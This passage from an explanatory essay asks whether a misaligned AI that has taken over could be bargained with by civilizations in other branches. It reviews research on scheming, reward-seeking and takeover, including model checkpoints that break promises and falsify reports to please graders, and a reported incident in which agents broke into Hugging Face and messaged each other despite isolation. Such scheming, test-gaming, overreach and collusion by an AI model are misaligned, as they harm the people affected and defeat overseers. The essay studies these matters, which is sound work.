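An AI that wants people to keep using it is harder to satisfy. Redwood Research points out that granting this wish could be a large concession if the AI wants to do the most important work. Letting it retire safely on a server would not give it what it wanted. The simulators would have to give it real work, and if it had already taken over one world, they would have to decide how much to trust it with.

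## Arguments about which goals training would produce

Whether a distant payer has anything to offer an AI depends on the AI's goal, and developers do not specify that goal directly. They usually train a neural network by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to the network's internal numbers, called parameters, each meant to raise its training score. Any goal the AI ends up with is a by-product of those adjustments.

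### Goals that earn the same score

In an example from Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), developers reward an AI for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. The AI might come to want coins within those ten minutes, or as many coins as possible over all time. If coins are the only gold things it has come across, it might want gold things in general. It might also want the reward that the coins bring. All four goals can lead to the same behaviour in training, so developers cannot tell from the scores alone which one the AI has learned.

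Developers can tell some of these goals apart by varying the tests. Carlsmith suggests a setting where gold cupcakes are easier to get than gold coins. An AI that wants gold in general will collect the cupcakes and score badly, and training then weakens that goal. To find a long-term goal, developers can let the AI give up coins now for more coins later, and penalize it if it accepts. This works best before the AI understands that it is in training, because after that it may refuse the trade to hide its goal.

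Concern for other branches is much harder to test. Suppose two AIs both follow causal decision theory, and one wants paperclips in every branch (k = 1) while the other wants them only in its own (k = 0). Neither can cause anything in another branch, so the first AI never has a reason to give up a paperclip here for one elsewhere. Developers therefore can't tell the two apart unless they can ask the AIs what they want and trust the answers. The AIs would behave differently only if they reasoned acausally.

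One of Carlsmith's main reasons for doubting that AIs will have long-term goals therefore barely applies to concern for other branches. He points out that long-term goals reduce reward. Suppose an AI has five minutes to work on a maths problem and cares whether anyone ever solves it. It might spend the time writing an appeal to the world to solve the problem within a century, and training would penalize that. Concern for other branches almost never reduces an AI's reward, so training does not select for or against it. Whether an AI has it depends on inductive biases, meaning the factors other than the data that lead a learning process to one solution rather than another.

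More demanding training would not settle whether an AI's goals extend beyond its surroundings. Carlsmith uses the word "slack" for how far an AI can fall short of the highest possible reward and still survive training. Training with little slack would weed out an AI that often neglects collecting coins to satisfy its curiosity. But such training could not favor wanting coins over wanting gold things if every gold thing in training was a coin, or wanting "more paperclips" over "more paperclips here" if every paperclip in training was nearby.

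Behaviour in training can also leave it unclear whether an AI's goals are indexical, meaning that they refer to the AI itself. An AI that wants a maths problem solved and an AI that wants to be the one who solves it will both work hard on the problem, but only the first would clearly gain from a solution in another branch.

Even when an AI learns a limit on its goal, the limit may be vague. Carlsmith notes that an AI might measure its tasks in simulated steps or mouse clicks instead of clock time. If it has learned to finish within 100 clicks, training has not determined how long that is in days or years. He takes this as a reason to expect goals that extend beyond the episode. Limits in space could be just as vague. An AI that learned to collect coins in a simulated maze would not have learned whether coins in the Andromeda galaxy count.

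### Reasons to expect local or reward-centred goals

Gradient descent responds only to consequences that have already happened when the developers adjust the AI. *Scheming AIs* defines an episode as the period of time over which training directly penalizes an AI for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no episode can last longer than six months, and most are probably much shorter. Everything in the payer's branch lies outside every episode, so the only thing training directly pushes the AI to care about is what happens nearby.

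Some training methods do not account for effects on even later parts of the same training run. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an agent can take 1 unit of reward each day or give 10 units to the next day's agent. Generous agents would receive far more in total, but policy gradients, a standard training method, would favor taking the unit because they compare the agent's options on a given day. Taking it yields 11 units rather than 10 if yesterday's agent was generous, and 1 rather than 0 if not. The method does not reinforce the habit of generosity that led to the higher reward. Carlsmith compares this to causal decision theory.

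Redwood Research likewise expects reinforcement learning, in theory, to favour causal reasoners, who would refuse to pay the driver after being rescued from the desert. If so, d could be zero even for an AI with a high k. Other methods can have the opposite effect. Carlsmith imagines developers who make 1,000 agents each play 100 computer games, then keep the agent that does best in the last game. This would favour an agent willing to sacrifice earlier games for the final result. Experiments with simple agents have produced both selfish and generous behaviour, depending on the method.

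These facts limit what training can select for, but an AI's goals could still extend further. Carlsmith points out that evolution has been running for only a few billion years, so it cannot have selected anyone for the effects of their actions in a trillion years. Yet longtermists try to influence events on that timescale. Developers may also want an AI with long-term goals. They might reward it for decisions that seem likely to raise a company's profits over decades, and the AI that scores best might be one that cares about those profits. But that goal would still be about one company, and nothing a payer did in another branch could further it.

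Another argument is that reward is the one thing all tasks have in common. Writing code and answering emails have different aims, but developers score both. Redwood Research has developed this idea since Carlsmith's report, and uses the term "fitness-seekers" for AIs that want reward or something closely related, such as continued use by developers.

The argument begins with a chain of causes in which a motive leads to actions, the actions earn reward, and the reward strengthens the motive, which then influences how the AI behaves in deployment. A fitness-seeker wants something near the end of this chain, such as the reward or the influence over deployment behavior. A schemer wants something that this influence could bring about later, such as a universe full of paperclips. A third kind of AI has a mix of motives from earlier in the chain, perhaps a liking for tidy code and a dislike of rude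 answers, which together happen to earn high reward.

All of these AIs can score about equally well, so Redwood Research looks for other differences. A fitness-seeker and a schemer each have a single goal that applies to every task, and every task can strengthen it. The jumble lacks this advantage. A schemer, however, has to keep working out that good behaviour today will lead to more paperclips later, and it must be ready to stop behaving well when that changes. If this reasoning never makes a difference in training, the AI may gradually lose it. It would then still try to get itself selected, but no longer for the sake of paperclips. An AI that once wanted paperclips everywhere could thus lose its interest in distant payment.

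Redwood Research itself thinks it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. For example, developers can instruct an AI during training to exploit a faulty test, so that an obedient AI gets as much reward as one that wants reward. A general desire for reward may also be less useful than it appears. If it only leads the AI to try to do well on tests, the AI could learn to do that without wanting reward. Carlsmith notes that before an AI knows it is in training, it may have no concept of the reward process, and so no way to form a goal about it. He thinks it could first come to care about something like human approval and later shift to caring about the ratings that record it.

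Evolution offers limited evidence that training would give AIs mostly local goals. It produced the only known minds as capable as ours, most of which care mainly about themselves, their families and their neighbours, and like training it selects on local results. But training has no clear counterpart to the pressure that made humans partial. An early human who fed strangers instead of her own children left fewer descendants, whereas an AI loses no reward by caring about paperclips in other branches.

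The comparison also counts against reward-centred goals. People sometimes liken the brain's pleasure system to reward in training, yet many would refuse to enter a machine that gave them constant pleasure. Carlsmith leaves open how good the analogy is. He notes that the pleasure system seems to leave a lot of slack, since many people could get more pleasure than they do, and that evolution would have selected against anyone who entered such a machine. Humans also did not come to want what evolution selected for, since few try to have as many children as possible.

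If AIs ended up with the same range of goals as humans, most would have a low but nonzero k, and larger offers might persuade many of them.

### Simplicity

If learning favours simple goals, it may favour goals without limits. For example, the phrase "as many paperclips as possible" is shorter than "as many paperclips as possible in this galaxy before the year 3000". As Carlsmith describes the basic idea, goals have no time limit by default, and developers would need to do extra work to make an AI indifferent to what happens after some date.

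Carlsmith distinguishes two ways simplicity could affect which goals training produces. A simple goal might occupy fewer parameters, leaving more of them for skills that earn reward. This could matter most early in training, when the network has few useful skills. Gradient descent might also lead to simpler solutions even when they earn no more reward. Carlsmith doubts that either effect is large. He expects the disadvantage of the extra reasoning that scheming requires to outweigh the advantage of a simpler goal.

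A related argument is that, among the AIs that would score well in training, there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. A schemer can want paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, because each of these goals gives it a reason to behave well in training and gain power later. An AI that earns high reward without scheming needs a much more specific goal, such as coins within the episode. Carlsmith mentions an obvious weakness in arguments of this type, which is that people build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not a car.

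Counting the possible goals favours those with limited reach. "More paperclips" has one unlimited version but many limited ones. Suppose each extra binary digit needed to describe a goal halves its probability, and specifying a limit takes ten digits. Each limited goal is then 1,024 times less likely than the unlimited one. But ten digits can specify 1,024 different limits, so all the limited goals together are as likely as the unlimited one. Training would rule out the limits that exclude its own test environments, which gives the unlimited goal some advantage. Even so, the simplest goal may be the most likely single outcome without being more likely than all the alternatives combined.

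A desire for reward may be equally simple. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whose comments Carlsmith quotes, thinks that an AI's goals will nearly always point to concepts in its model of the world. If so, storing a goal takes little extra information when the AI already has the concept, and an AI that understands its training already has a concept of reward. Any AI that acts in the world also needs some concept of "here", but it can do almost any job without thinking about other branches.

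An unlimited goal may also be less simple than it sounds, because it needs rules for weighing branches and ranking infinite worlds. An AI that cares only about what it can affect may need neither. Simplicity therefore gives some support to goals with no end date, but only weak support to goals that include other branches.

### Reflection

Training might leave an AI with a mix of habits and half-formed desires, most of them loosely connected with gold coins, rather than a well-defined goal. *Scheming AIs* describes how such an AI could later think about what it "really wants" and settle on having as many coins as possible over all time. Some people similarly begin with ordinary human impulses and become longtermists after studying moral philosophy.

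Redwood Research gives two reasons why reflection could replace an AI's desire for reward with a longer-term goal. First, wanting reward now gives an AI little reason to care what it will want tomorrow, but even a slight long-term desire gives it a reason to preserve and strengthen that desire. However, Redwood Research notes that changing one's future motives also has short-term effects, so short-term desires may compete with long-term ones. Second, the concept of reward fits badly with many situations a powerful AI might consider, such as having complete control over its own reward or deciding what to do with the stars.

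Carlsmith is sceptical that reflection leads reliably in this direction. Some people do difficult intellectual work well despite having little interest in putting their values in order. Many who do reflect still choose short-term goals. He worries that the many longtermists drawn to AI alignment may assume that any rational mind would come to agree with them.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether people in the future will agree about what is good, gives further reason for doubt. Two people who walk from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. In the same way, AIs with similar training could reach very different goals after long reflection, and only some of those goals might be universe-wide.

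People may also refuse to follow reflection wherever it leads. Forethought points out that politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is mistaken. In another example, you are buying your partner a birthday present, and you suspect that you could no longer justify favouring your partner over anyone else after countless years of ethical thought. You might well buy the present anyway. Similarly, an AI could recognize that its attachment to one galaxy is arbitrary and still keep it.

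Reflection could also stop before the AI comes to value payment in distant universes. An AI might extend its concern from the next ten minutes to all of time and still care only about the coins it can affect. To go further, it would have to form a view about places where it can cause nothing, which a causal reasoner has no practical reason to do. An acausal reasoner does have a reason, but it may conclude that it doesn't care what happens there.

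### Moral ideas from human text

Language models first learn to predict human writing, which includes the idea that suffering matters equally wherever it occurs. Developers then often train a model to have a particular character, which may include impartial moral ideas. An AI could learn from both sources to care about outcomes regardless of how far away they are.

Some evidence suggests that language models understand morality well. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes asking GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research, it said it would not, because the point was to save lives and avoid needless harm. Thorstad infers that we should not expect advanced AIs to follow badly worded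 goals as blindly as simple programs do.

But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is better evidence of what it knows than of what it would do. Human writing is also full of loyalty to families and nations, and an AI could learn that instead. Training in honesty might only produce an AI that, as in one of Carlsmith's examples, wants its own answers to be honest and doesn't care about their consequences. In that case, k would remain at zero.

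An AI that fully adopted impartial morality would probably spare humans without any payment. A payer needs to influence the AIs that did not fully adopt it, and so has to hope that such an AI learned from humans to care about every place equally but did not learn to care about humans. This combination would be odd, but it could occur if, for example, an AI wanted to replace everyone with as many blissful digital minds as possible, wherever those minds existed.

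### Scheming and ambitious goals

In a 2023 report, Carlsmith examined whether AIs would scheme, that is, behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A schemer must care about something beyond the current episode, and he describes three ways an AI could come to do so. An AI might want coins over all time before it knows that other episodes exist, then discover that it is in training and begin to scheme. A scientific AI that already understands training might come to want to learn as much about the universe as it can. Or gradient descent might produce a long-term goal because that goal leads the AI to scheme, which raises its reward.

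Carlsmith suggests that an AI that wants to maximize something "over all of space and time" is much more likely to scheme than one that wants little. If training creates whatever goal is needed to make an AI scheme, that goal might therefore be very ambitious.

However, gradient descent would have to produce a long-term goal through tiny steps that each raise the reward. Carlsmith imagines a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, and doubts that any tiny change to the connections in his brain would make him a longtermist. The change is harder still if goals are mixed up with habits and skills instead of being stored separately. But Carlsmith does not entirely trust his intuition, because people once found it equally hard to believe that eyes could evolve. There are also many possible long-term goals, which makes it more likely that one is within reach of training, just as someone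 with a hundred Chinese restaurants and ten Mexican ones within ten miles of home probably lives closest to a Chinese one.

These arguments left Carlsmith fairly worried about scheming but not confident that it would happen. Redwood Research's later work on fitness-seekers gives more weight to AIs that value being selected as an end in itself. The disagreement matters to a payer because a schemer may want paperclips, while a fitness-seeker wants something that only its own branch can provide. Yet a schemer need not care about other branches either. It schemes because it hopes to control part of the universe, and it would have just as much reason to do so if it cared about nothing outside that part.

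### What a takeover would reveal

A payer deals only with AIs that have taken over, and taking over is evidence about what an AI wants. An AI with modest goals has less to gain from it than one that wants the whole galaxy. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could change the odds that an AI the payer deals with has modest goals.

| What the AI wants | Share of all AIs | Chance that it takes over | Share of AIs that take over |
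|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or survival | 60% | 1% | 13% |
| As many paperclips as possible within its reach | 30% | 10% | 65% |
| As many paperclips as possible everywhere | 10% | 10% | 22% |

In this example, AIs with universe-wide values make up 10 per cent of all AIs and 22 per cent of the winners. Their share rises only because the modest AIs' share falls. Ambitious AIs that care only about what they can reach still outnumber them three to one, because both kinds have the same reason to take over.

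How much a takeover reveals about an AI's goal depends on a long-running dispute about instrumental convergence, the idea that power, resources and survival are useful for almost any final goal. If nearly every capable AI would take over to get them, a takeover is little evidence of what the winner's goal is. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments do not show that nearly every capable AI would do so. Even if power would help an agent achieve its goal, it does not follow that the agent would pursue power, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad says he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

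Slight misalignment would not be enough to motivate a takeover. An AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea, for example, would have no obvious reason to overthrow anyone. Thorstad describes two more serious forms of misalignment, in which an AI either gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans or values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm. If he is right, a takeover would be strong evidence that the AI had one of these defects.

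An AI that hardly minds harming humans could take over for something modest, such as finishing a bridge, and might give up the Earth for very little. An AI that values paperclips enough to outweigh any harm is more likely to value resources linearly and demand the full price. But either kind could be indifferent to everything outside its own branch.

The best-known mathematical argument for power-seeking has the same gap. Alexander Turner and colleagues published it in 2021, and Thorstad examines it in detail. In one of their examples, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. Each room contains several states that the agent can move between, while shutting down leads to only one state. Suppose the agent values being shut down at 3, the best states on the left at 2 and the best on the right at 1. It will shut down. But if the 3 is swapped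 with one of the 1s, the agent will go right. Turner and colleagues prove that at least as many rearrangements of the values favour keeping more possibilities open as favour keeping fewer.

Thorstad objects that an agent acts on its own values and not on rearrangements of them, so the theorem matters only if training could easily have produced the rearranged values. He also replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. The theorem then favours Dreamland over both rooms. If AIs would behave that way, developers could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. If a clever AI would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour. This should also make one cautious about arguments that count possible goals, whether they favour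 schemers or goals with limited reach.

For a payer, the most important feature of the model is that the agent's rewards come only from states it visits itself. Even if the theorem proved that AIs will seek power, it would prove this for agents with entirely local goals, which can find a galaxy useful without caring about other branches.

An AI might also take over only to protect itself. Redwood Research is especially concerned about AIs that want to keep influencing how the deployed system behaves, since nobody can replace an AI that has total power. Developers who notice an AI chasing reward and train that behaviour away could accidentally make such AIs more common, because they may be left with one that is better at avoiding notice. Carlsmith also mentions a possibility he considers highly speculative, that anthropic capture by misaligned AIs might lead AIs with short-term goals to help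 with a takeover.

An AI may seize power for one motive and then be guided by another. Redwood Research expects real AIs to have mixed motives, and notes that once an AI's short-term desires are mostly satisfied, a small long-term desire can have more influence on what it does. Suppose an AI seizes power to secure its reward, needs one planet to do so, and has a faint desire for paperclips everywhere. If sparing the humans does not endanger its reward, whether it spares them depends only on its desire for paperclips. If that desire is linear, then with the weights used earlier, the AI will give up the Earth for just over nine planets, as a pure paperclip maximizer would.

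Finnveden warns that misaligned AIs might lack universe-wide values by default, which fits these arguments, although he gives no probability. He offers this as one reason why ECL should do little to reduce concern about AI takeover. His calculation of how much ECL should increase our concern for distant civilizations excludes those with purely local preferences, because they have no comparable reason to cooperate and our decision to cooperate is therefore no evidence about theirs.

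A payer that can work out which AIs have local goals could leave them out in the same way. Suppose humans lose in branches with 90 per cent of the total weight, and a fifth of the AIs that win there want paperclips everywhere while the rest have purely local goals. The AIs open to payment then have a combined weight of 0.18, compared with 0.1 for the payer, so an offer of just over 1.8 planets is enough to save the Earth in all their branches. A larger offer would not save anyone in the branches where the AI's goals are purely local.

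## What experiments show about the goals of existing models

Experiments give good evidence that some existing language models pursue reward. The evidence about how models value larger amounts is weaker because it comes mostly from asking them. There is hardly any evidence about whether a model cares about places it can never reach or observe.

### Models that follow the grader

A model whose goal is to get high scores from its grader, the automatic process that scores its work, behaves just like a model whose goal is to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart. The researchers, from the AI safety organization Apollo Research and from OpenAI, changed what models believed about the grader and observed whether their behaviour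 changed accordingly.

One of their tests concerns quotation marks in computer code, where single and double marks work equally well. The researchers make two copies of a model. They train one on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers that imply the grader prefers double marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. They train the other on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents describe only these preferences and never show a model acting on them. Both copies then write code. If the model follows the grader, the first copy should use double marks more often than the second.

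The basic measure is the difference in how often the two copies use double marks. A rate already close to 0 or 100 per cent cannot move much further, so the researchers usually compare log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rate.

The researchers set the grader's preferences against a second party's because documents about one party alone gave ambiguous results. In an early trial, they gave a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership documents in which EU law favoured a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and it adopted the style. A model might similarly copy the grader's taste because it assumes that users share it.

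The researchers could have described the conflict in the model's instructions instead, but a capable model may recognize this as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that choice. Any experiment that only asks a model what it wants has the same weakness.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose parameters are public: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, and the researchers think their training did not fully overcome this.

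They then examined four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader more strongly when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The models' choices between the other three parties changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming problems but mixed on some longer tasks, and the researchers do not know why.

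The largest effects appeared in tasks that tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use an editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish its work. From the documents, one copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership wants honesty, while the other learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards finished tasks | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty |
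|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds that the model broke its promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and by nearly 70 in the late one. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents, so the main effect came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. A second task, in which the model is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

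Redwood Research supplied two more models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by altering the tests. When the models chose between two equivalent ways of building a list, learning to cheat raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer. The invented documents never mentioned the cheats, which suggests that both models had acquired a wider tendency to please graders.

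These results are about what models do, so they are better evidence of the goals models act on than the models' own accounts of their values. But they don't show why a model wants to please the grader, because models with different motives could behave alike in every one of these tests. A model may value high scores for their own sake, in which case k is zero and a payer would have to rely on simulations. Or it may be a schemer that seeks high scores to protect a plan to fill the universe with paperclips, in which case distant planets might tempt it.

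An extension of the method could distinguish a schemer from a model that values the score itself by changing what the model believes a high score leads to. A schemer should lose interest in the grader once it believes the grader cannot affect its long-term plans, while a model that values the score itself should stay interested. Reading the model's written reasoning would not be enough to tell which kind it is, because a model can discuss what the grader wants without mentioning why it cares.

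The experiments also don't show how much future reward a model wants. All the tasks were short, and a model that cares only about its current score would have behaved the same as one that wants high scores for as long as possible. The second model could gain something from Matolcsi's simulations, but the first usually could not.

Another result gives his scheme a little support. The late checkpoint changed its behaviour in response to a grader's preferences that it had learned only from invented documents. An AI like this might also adapt to simulators it had never met, if it came to think of them as its graders. However, the documents described the kind of grader that had scored the model throughout training, and a civilization in another branch would be much less familiar.

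Højmark and colleagues' evidence of a rise comes from only one training run of one family of models. If their method finds no effect in a new model, the model may have failed to recall the documents during the task. Training on invented documents could also change a model in unintended ways, and the team did not compare the original and altered models on a wide range of unrelated tasks.

### Motives in the Hugging Face incident

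An accident in July 2026 provided evidence from longer tasks. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that take many steps on their own, when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, studied about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and private reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model.

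Many of these agents had exercises that nobody could solve in the permitted way. They looked for another way to pass, and hoped to find information on Hugging Face about the program that would score them. The investigators had an AI label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, an interest in solutions or records of other attempts in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. It judged the main motive to be the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they think these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

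The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any answer obtained by cheating. According to the investigators, OpenAI used no such check, and the agents could have received a perfect score by submitting answers they already had. Like the late o3 checkpoint, they acted on their beliefs about what would earn a high score.

Their actions had real consequences, so the incident is stronger evidence about their motives than a questionnaire would be. But wanting to pass is not necessarily a reward-centred goal, since an agent that wants to complete its assigned task may equate passing with completing it. The difference matters little to a payer, because both goals are local.

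Some behaviour does not fit a purely selfish wish to pass. Several agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances so that others could learn how the scoring worked. The results would arrive only after the agent running the experiment had stopped, and one such agent noted that it would never see them and called the act altruistic. Of all the evidence, this comes closest to showing that an AI cares about outcomes it cannot observe.

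Volunteering may show only a faint concern, because many of the volunteers had little computing budget left or thought they had already spoiled their chances of passing. One reasoned that the value of its own run might already be near zero. An agent that gives up almost nothing will accept the exchange even if k is tiny. Another agent called off its experiment when it decided the risk to its task was too high for the expected benefit.

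The volunteers may also have thought they were doing their job. Other agents assigned them work and pressed them to keep their promises, and one researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had in some cases included cooperation with other agents. The agents they helped were also on the same computer systems, where the volunteers could affect them. Their behaviour is therefore some evidence about whether AIs care what happens after they stop running, but much weaker evidence about whether they care about things they cannot affect.

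The incident also bears on whether an AI regards a copy as itself. Agents assigned the same exercise called one another exact duplicates and formed teams. One that was running low on budget passed its notes to a newcomer with the same exercise and far more budget. An AI that counted a copy's success as its own would behave like this. But these agents also helped others with different exercises, so a general habit of cooperation explains their behaviour equally well.

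Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which made errors that the team sometimes took a while to notice. The team suspects that the agents summarized the reasoning too charitably. It also could not question the internal model that had done most of the hacking.

### How models value larger amounts

None of this shows how much more a model would value ten planets than one. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models thousands of simple choices to study how they compare outcomes. Each question described two states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model preferred. The model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders, since the order can affect the answer.

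They then looked for numbers that would explain the answers. Their statistical model gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent replies. The probability that the model prefers outcome x to outcome y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the function that gives the area under a bell curve up to a certain point. If the utilities are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and it rises as the gap between them grows.

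Larger models gave answers that fitted this pattern better. They were also less likely to prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples contained such a cycle. Payment requires at least this much consistency, because an AI with cyclic preferences would have no stable amount that it would accept in exchange for the Earth.

The acceptance condition for a trade also assumes that an AI multiplies the value of an outcome by its probability. Mazeika and colleagues compared each model's utility for a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average utility of the possible results. The two were closer in larger models. But Soares's example involves odds of 1 in 2⁷⁵, and a model that values an even chance sensibly could still ignore odds that small.

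To see how preferences depend on quantity, the researchers offered outcomes of the form "N units of X", where X might be human lives in a certain country. A logarithmic curve often fitted the answers very well:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b.

On this curve, each doubling of N adds the same amount of utility, so saving 200 lives instead of 100 adds as much as saving 2,000 instead of 1,000. The concern expressed in the models' answers keeps growing with the number affected, but much more slowly than the number itself.

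How much a payer would have to offer depends on whether the curve applies to the total in each branch or to the size of each gain or loss. Suppose an AI uses the similar curve ln(1 + x), and the branches have the same weights as before. If the curve applies to totals, and the AI has 1,000 planets while the payer's branch has no paperclips, the AI will give up the Earth for a hundredth of a planet. If the curve applies to gains and losses, giving up one planet is a loss of 0.9 × ln 2 and a payment of x planets is worth 0.1 × ln(1 + x), so the payer must offer more than 511 planets. The questions about N lives do not distinguish these cases, because they do not include how many lives there are already.

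The answers also showed that GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, and its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the same model may deny such a preference if asked outright. A model's direct statements can thus disagree with its pattern of choices, even before anyone looks at its behaviour. GPT-4o's partiality towards particular groups and itself does not show that it cares less about people who are farther away.

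To test how distance in time affects models' preferences, the researchers asked them to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one to sixty months. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic discount, 1/(1 + hn), where n is the delay and h sets how fast value falls. Under this formula, each further year of delay reduces value by a smaller percentage than the year before. Larger models' answers fitted the hyperbolic curve better than smaller models' did, and fitted a constant percentage discount less well.

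The shape of the discount would matter a great deal over very long delays. If a payer delivers after a thousand years, it would have to offer about 100 planets for the Earth under a hyperbolic discount that takes off 1 per cent in the first year, compared with 208,000 under a constant discount of 1 per cent a year. For delivery after ten thousand years, the hyperbolic figure rises only to about 920. But the experiment stopped at five years, and it is unclear what money means to a language model. The models may just have learned how people talk about waiting for money.

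Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, in addition to choices between two options. For example, they asked which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum, and checked whether it named the one it had given the highest utility. The largest models did so more than 60 per cent of the time. This shows that the preferences carry over to another kind of question, but the questions were hypothetical and the models gave nothing up by answering.

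More capable models had more similar utilities, even when they came from different developers. This could help a payer guess which goals to reward. The researchers suspect that the similarity comes from shared training text. Branches that split recently would contain mostly the same text, so AIs in them might develop similar goals. But if those goals were all local, the payer couldn't satisfy them even if it knew exactly what they were.

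### A test of concern for unreachable outcomes

None of these experiments asked a model to choose between a nearby gain and a larger one beyond its reach. A direct test could fix the nearby gain at one unit of something the model values and vary the distant gain from one unit to a million. The model would be told that it will never observe the distant gain or learn anything about it.

The first version of the experiment should let the model cause the distant gain, for example by loading a ship that will never report back. If the model refused an offer from another branch, it might do so only because it reasons causally. A refusal in the ship case is more likely to reflect what the model cares about.

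Suppose the model chooses the nearby unit until the ship can deliver 20 units. If its value is linear, k = 1/20 = 0.05. If its value follows the curve ln(1 + x), k = ln 2/ln 21 ≈ 0.23. To find out which is right, researchers would also offer gambles in which every outcome is nearby, and would specify that both places start with none of the good. They could later add a large amount to the distant place to see whether the model cares about the total there.

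If the model never chooses the distant gain, its concern for distant gains may be capped, or it may have none (k = 0). Researchers can distinguish these cases by shrinking the nearby gain, even to a thousandth of a unit.

| What the model does | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Chooses the distant gain as soon as it is slightly larger | k close to 1 |
| Switches only when the distant gain is much larger | Low k, or quickly diminishing value |
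| Switches only when the nearby gain is tiny | A cap on concern for distant things |
| Never switches | k = 0, or disbelief in the distant gain |
| Switches when its beliefs about the grader change | A wish for reward |

Two more comparisons would show whether distance or observing the result matters to the model. In the first, the distant place sends back a report. If the model ignores the ship but accepts a gain in the same place when a report comes back, observing the result matters. In the second, the gain is nearby but the model never sees it. If the model accepts unseen gains nearby but not far away, location matters.

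Asking questions would measure only stated preferences. A stricter test would give an agent a limited computing budget for a task it has been working on, and let it spend some of that budget on tasks in another system whose results it will never see. Researchers could vary how many of those tasks one unit of budget completes. They could also use the method of Højmark and colleagues, training one copy of the agent to believe that the grader rewards local work and another to believe that it rewards distant work. If the copies choose differently, the apparent concern for distant tasks is at least partly concern for reward.

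Researchers would need to check the test on models whose goals they already know. They could train one model to want a certain good only in its own surroundings and another to want it everywhere, then see whether the test distinguishes them. The good should have no moral importance, because a model that would save distant lives may only be repeating what people write about ethics. A payer needs to know how an AI with unwanted goals would treat distant paperclips.

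It would make sense only then to replace the ship with a payer in another branch that predicts the model's choice. A model that loads the ship but turns down the payer may reason causally, doubt that the payer exists, or care only about its own branch. Researchers could narrow this down by giving the model Newcomb's problem with all the money in its own surroundings. If it takes only the box that the predictor may have filled, causal reasoning is probably not why it turned down the payer.

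## Proposals to shape the goals of an AI that might turn out misaligned

Developers who fail to align an AI will still have influenced which goals it ends up with. Some researchers would use that influence to make a misaligned AI care about distant civilizations and cooperate with them, which would also leave it open to payment in distant universes. Others would make it content with little, so that its developers could pay it themselves. The two aims conflict on several points.

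### Openness to distant cooperation

Finnveden lists ways to improve how a misaligned AI behaves towards distant civilizations. Developers could try to keep it from becoming spiteful, that is, from wanting other agents' goals to fail. They could try to prevent it from making bad decisions early on, since people today can influence those more than anything it does later. They could also make it sympathetic to ECL, or give it what Nick Bostrom in 2014 called value porosity, meaning that it cares about the whole universe but has wishes that others can satisfy with very few resources.

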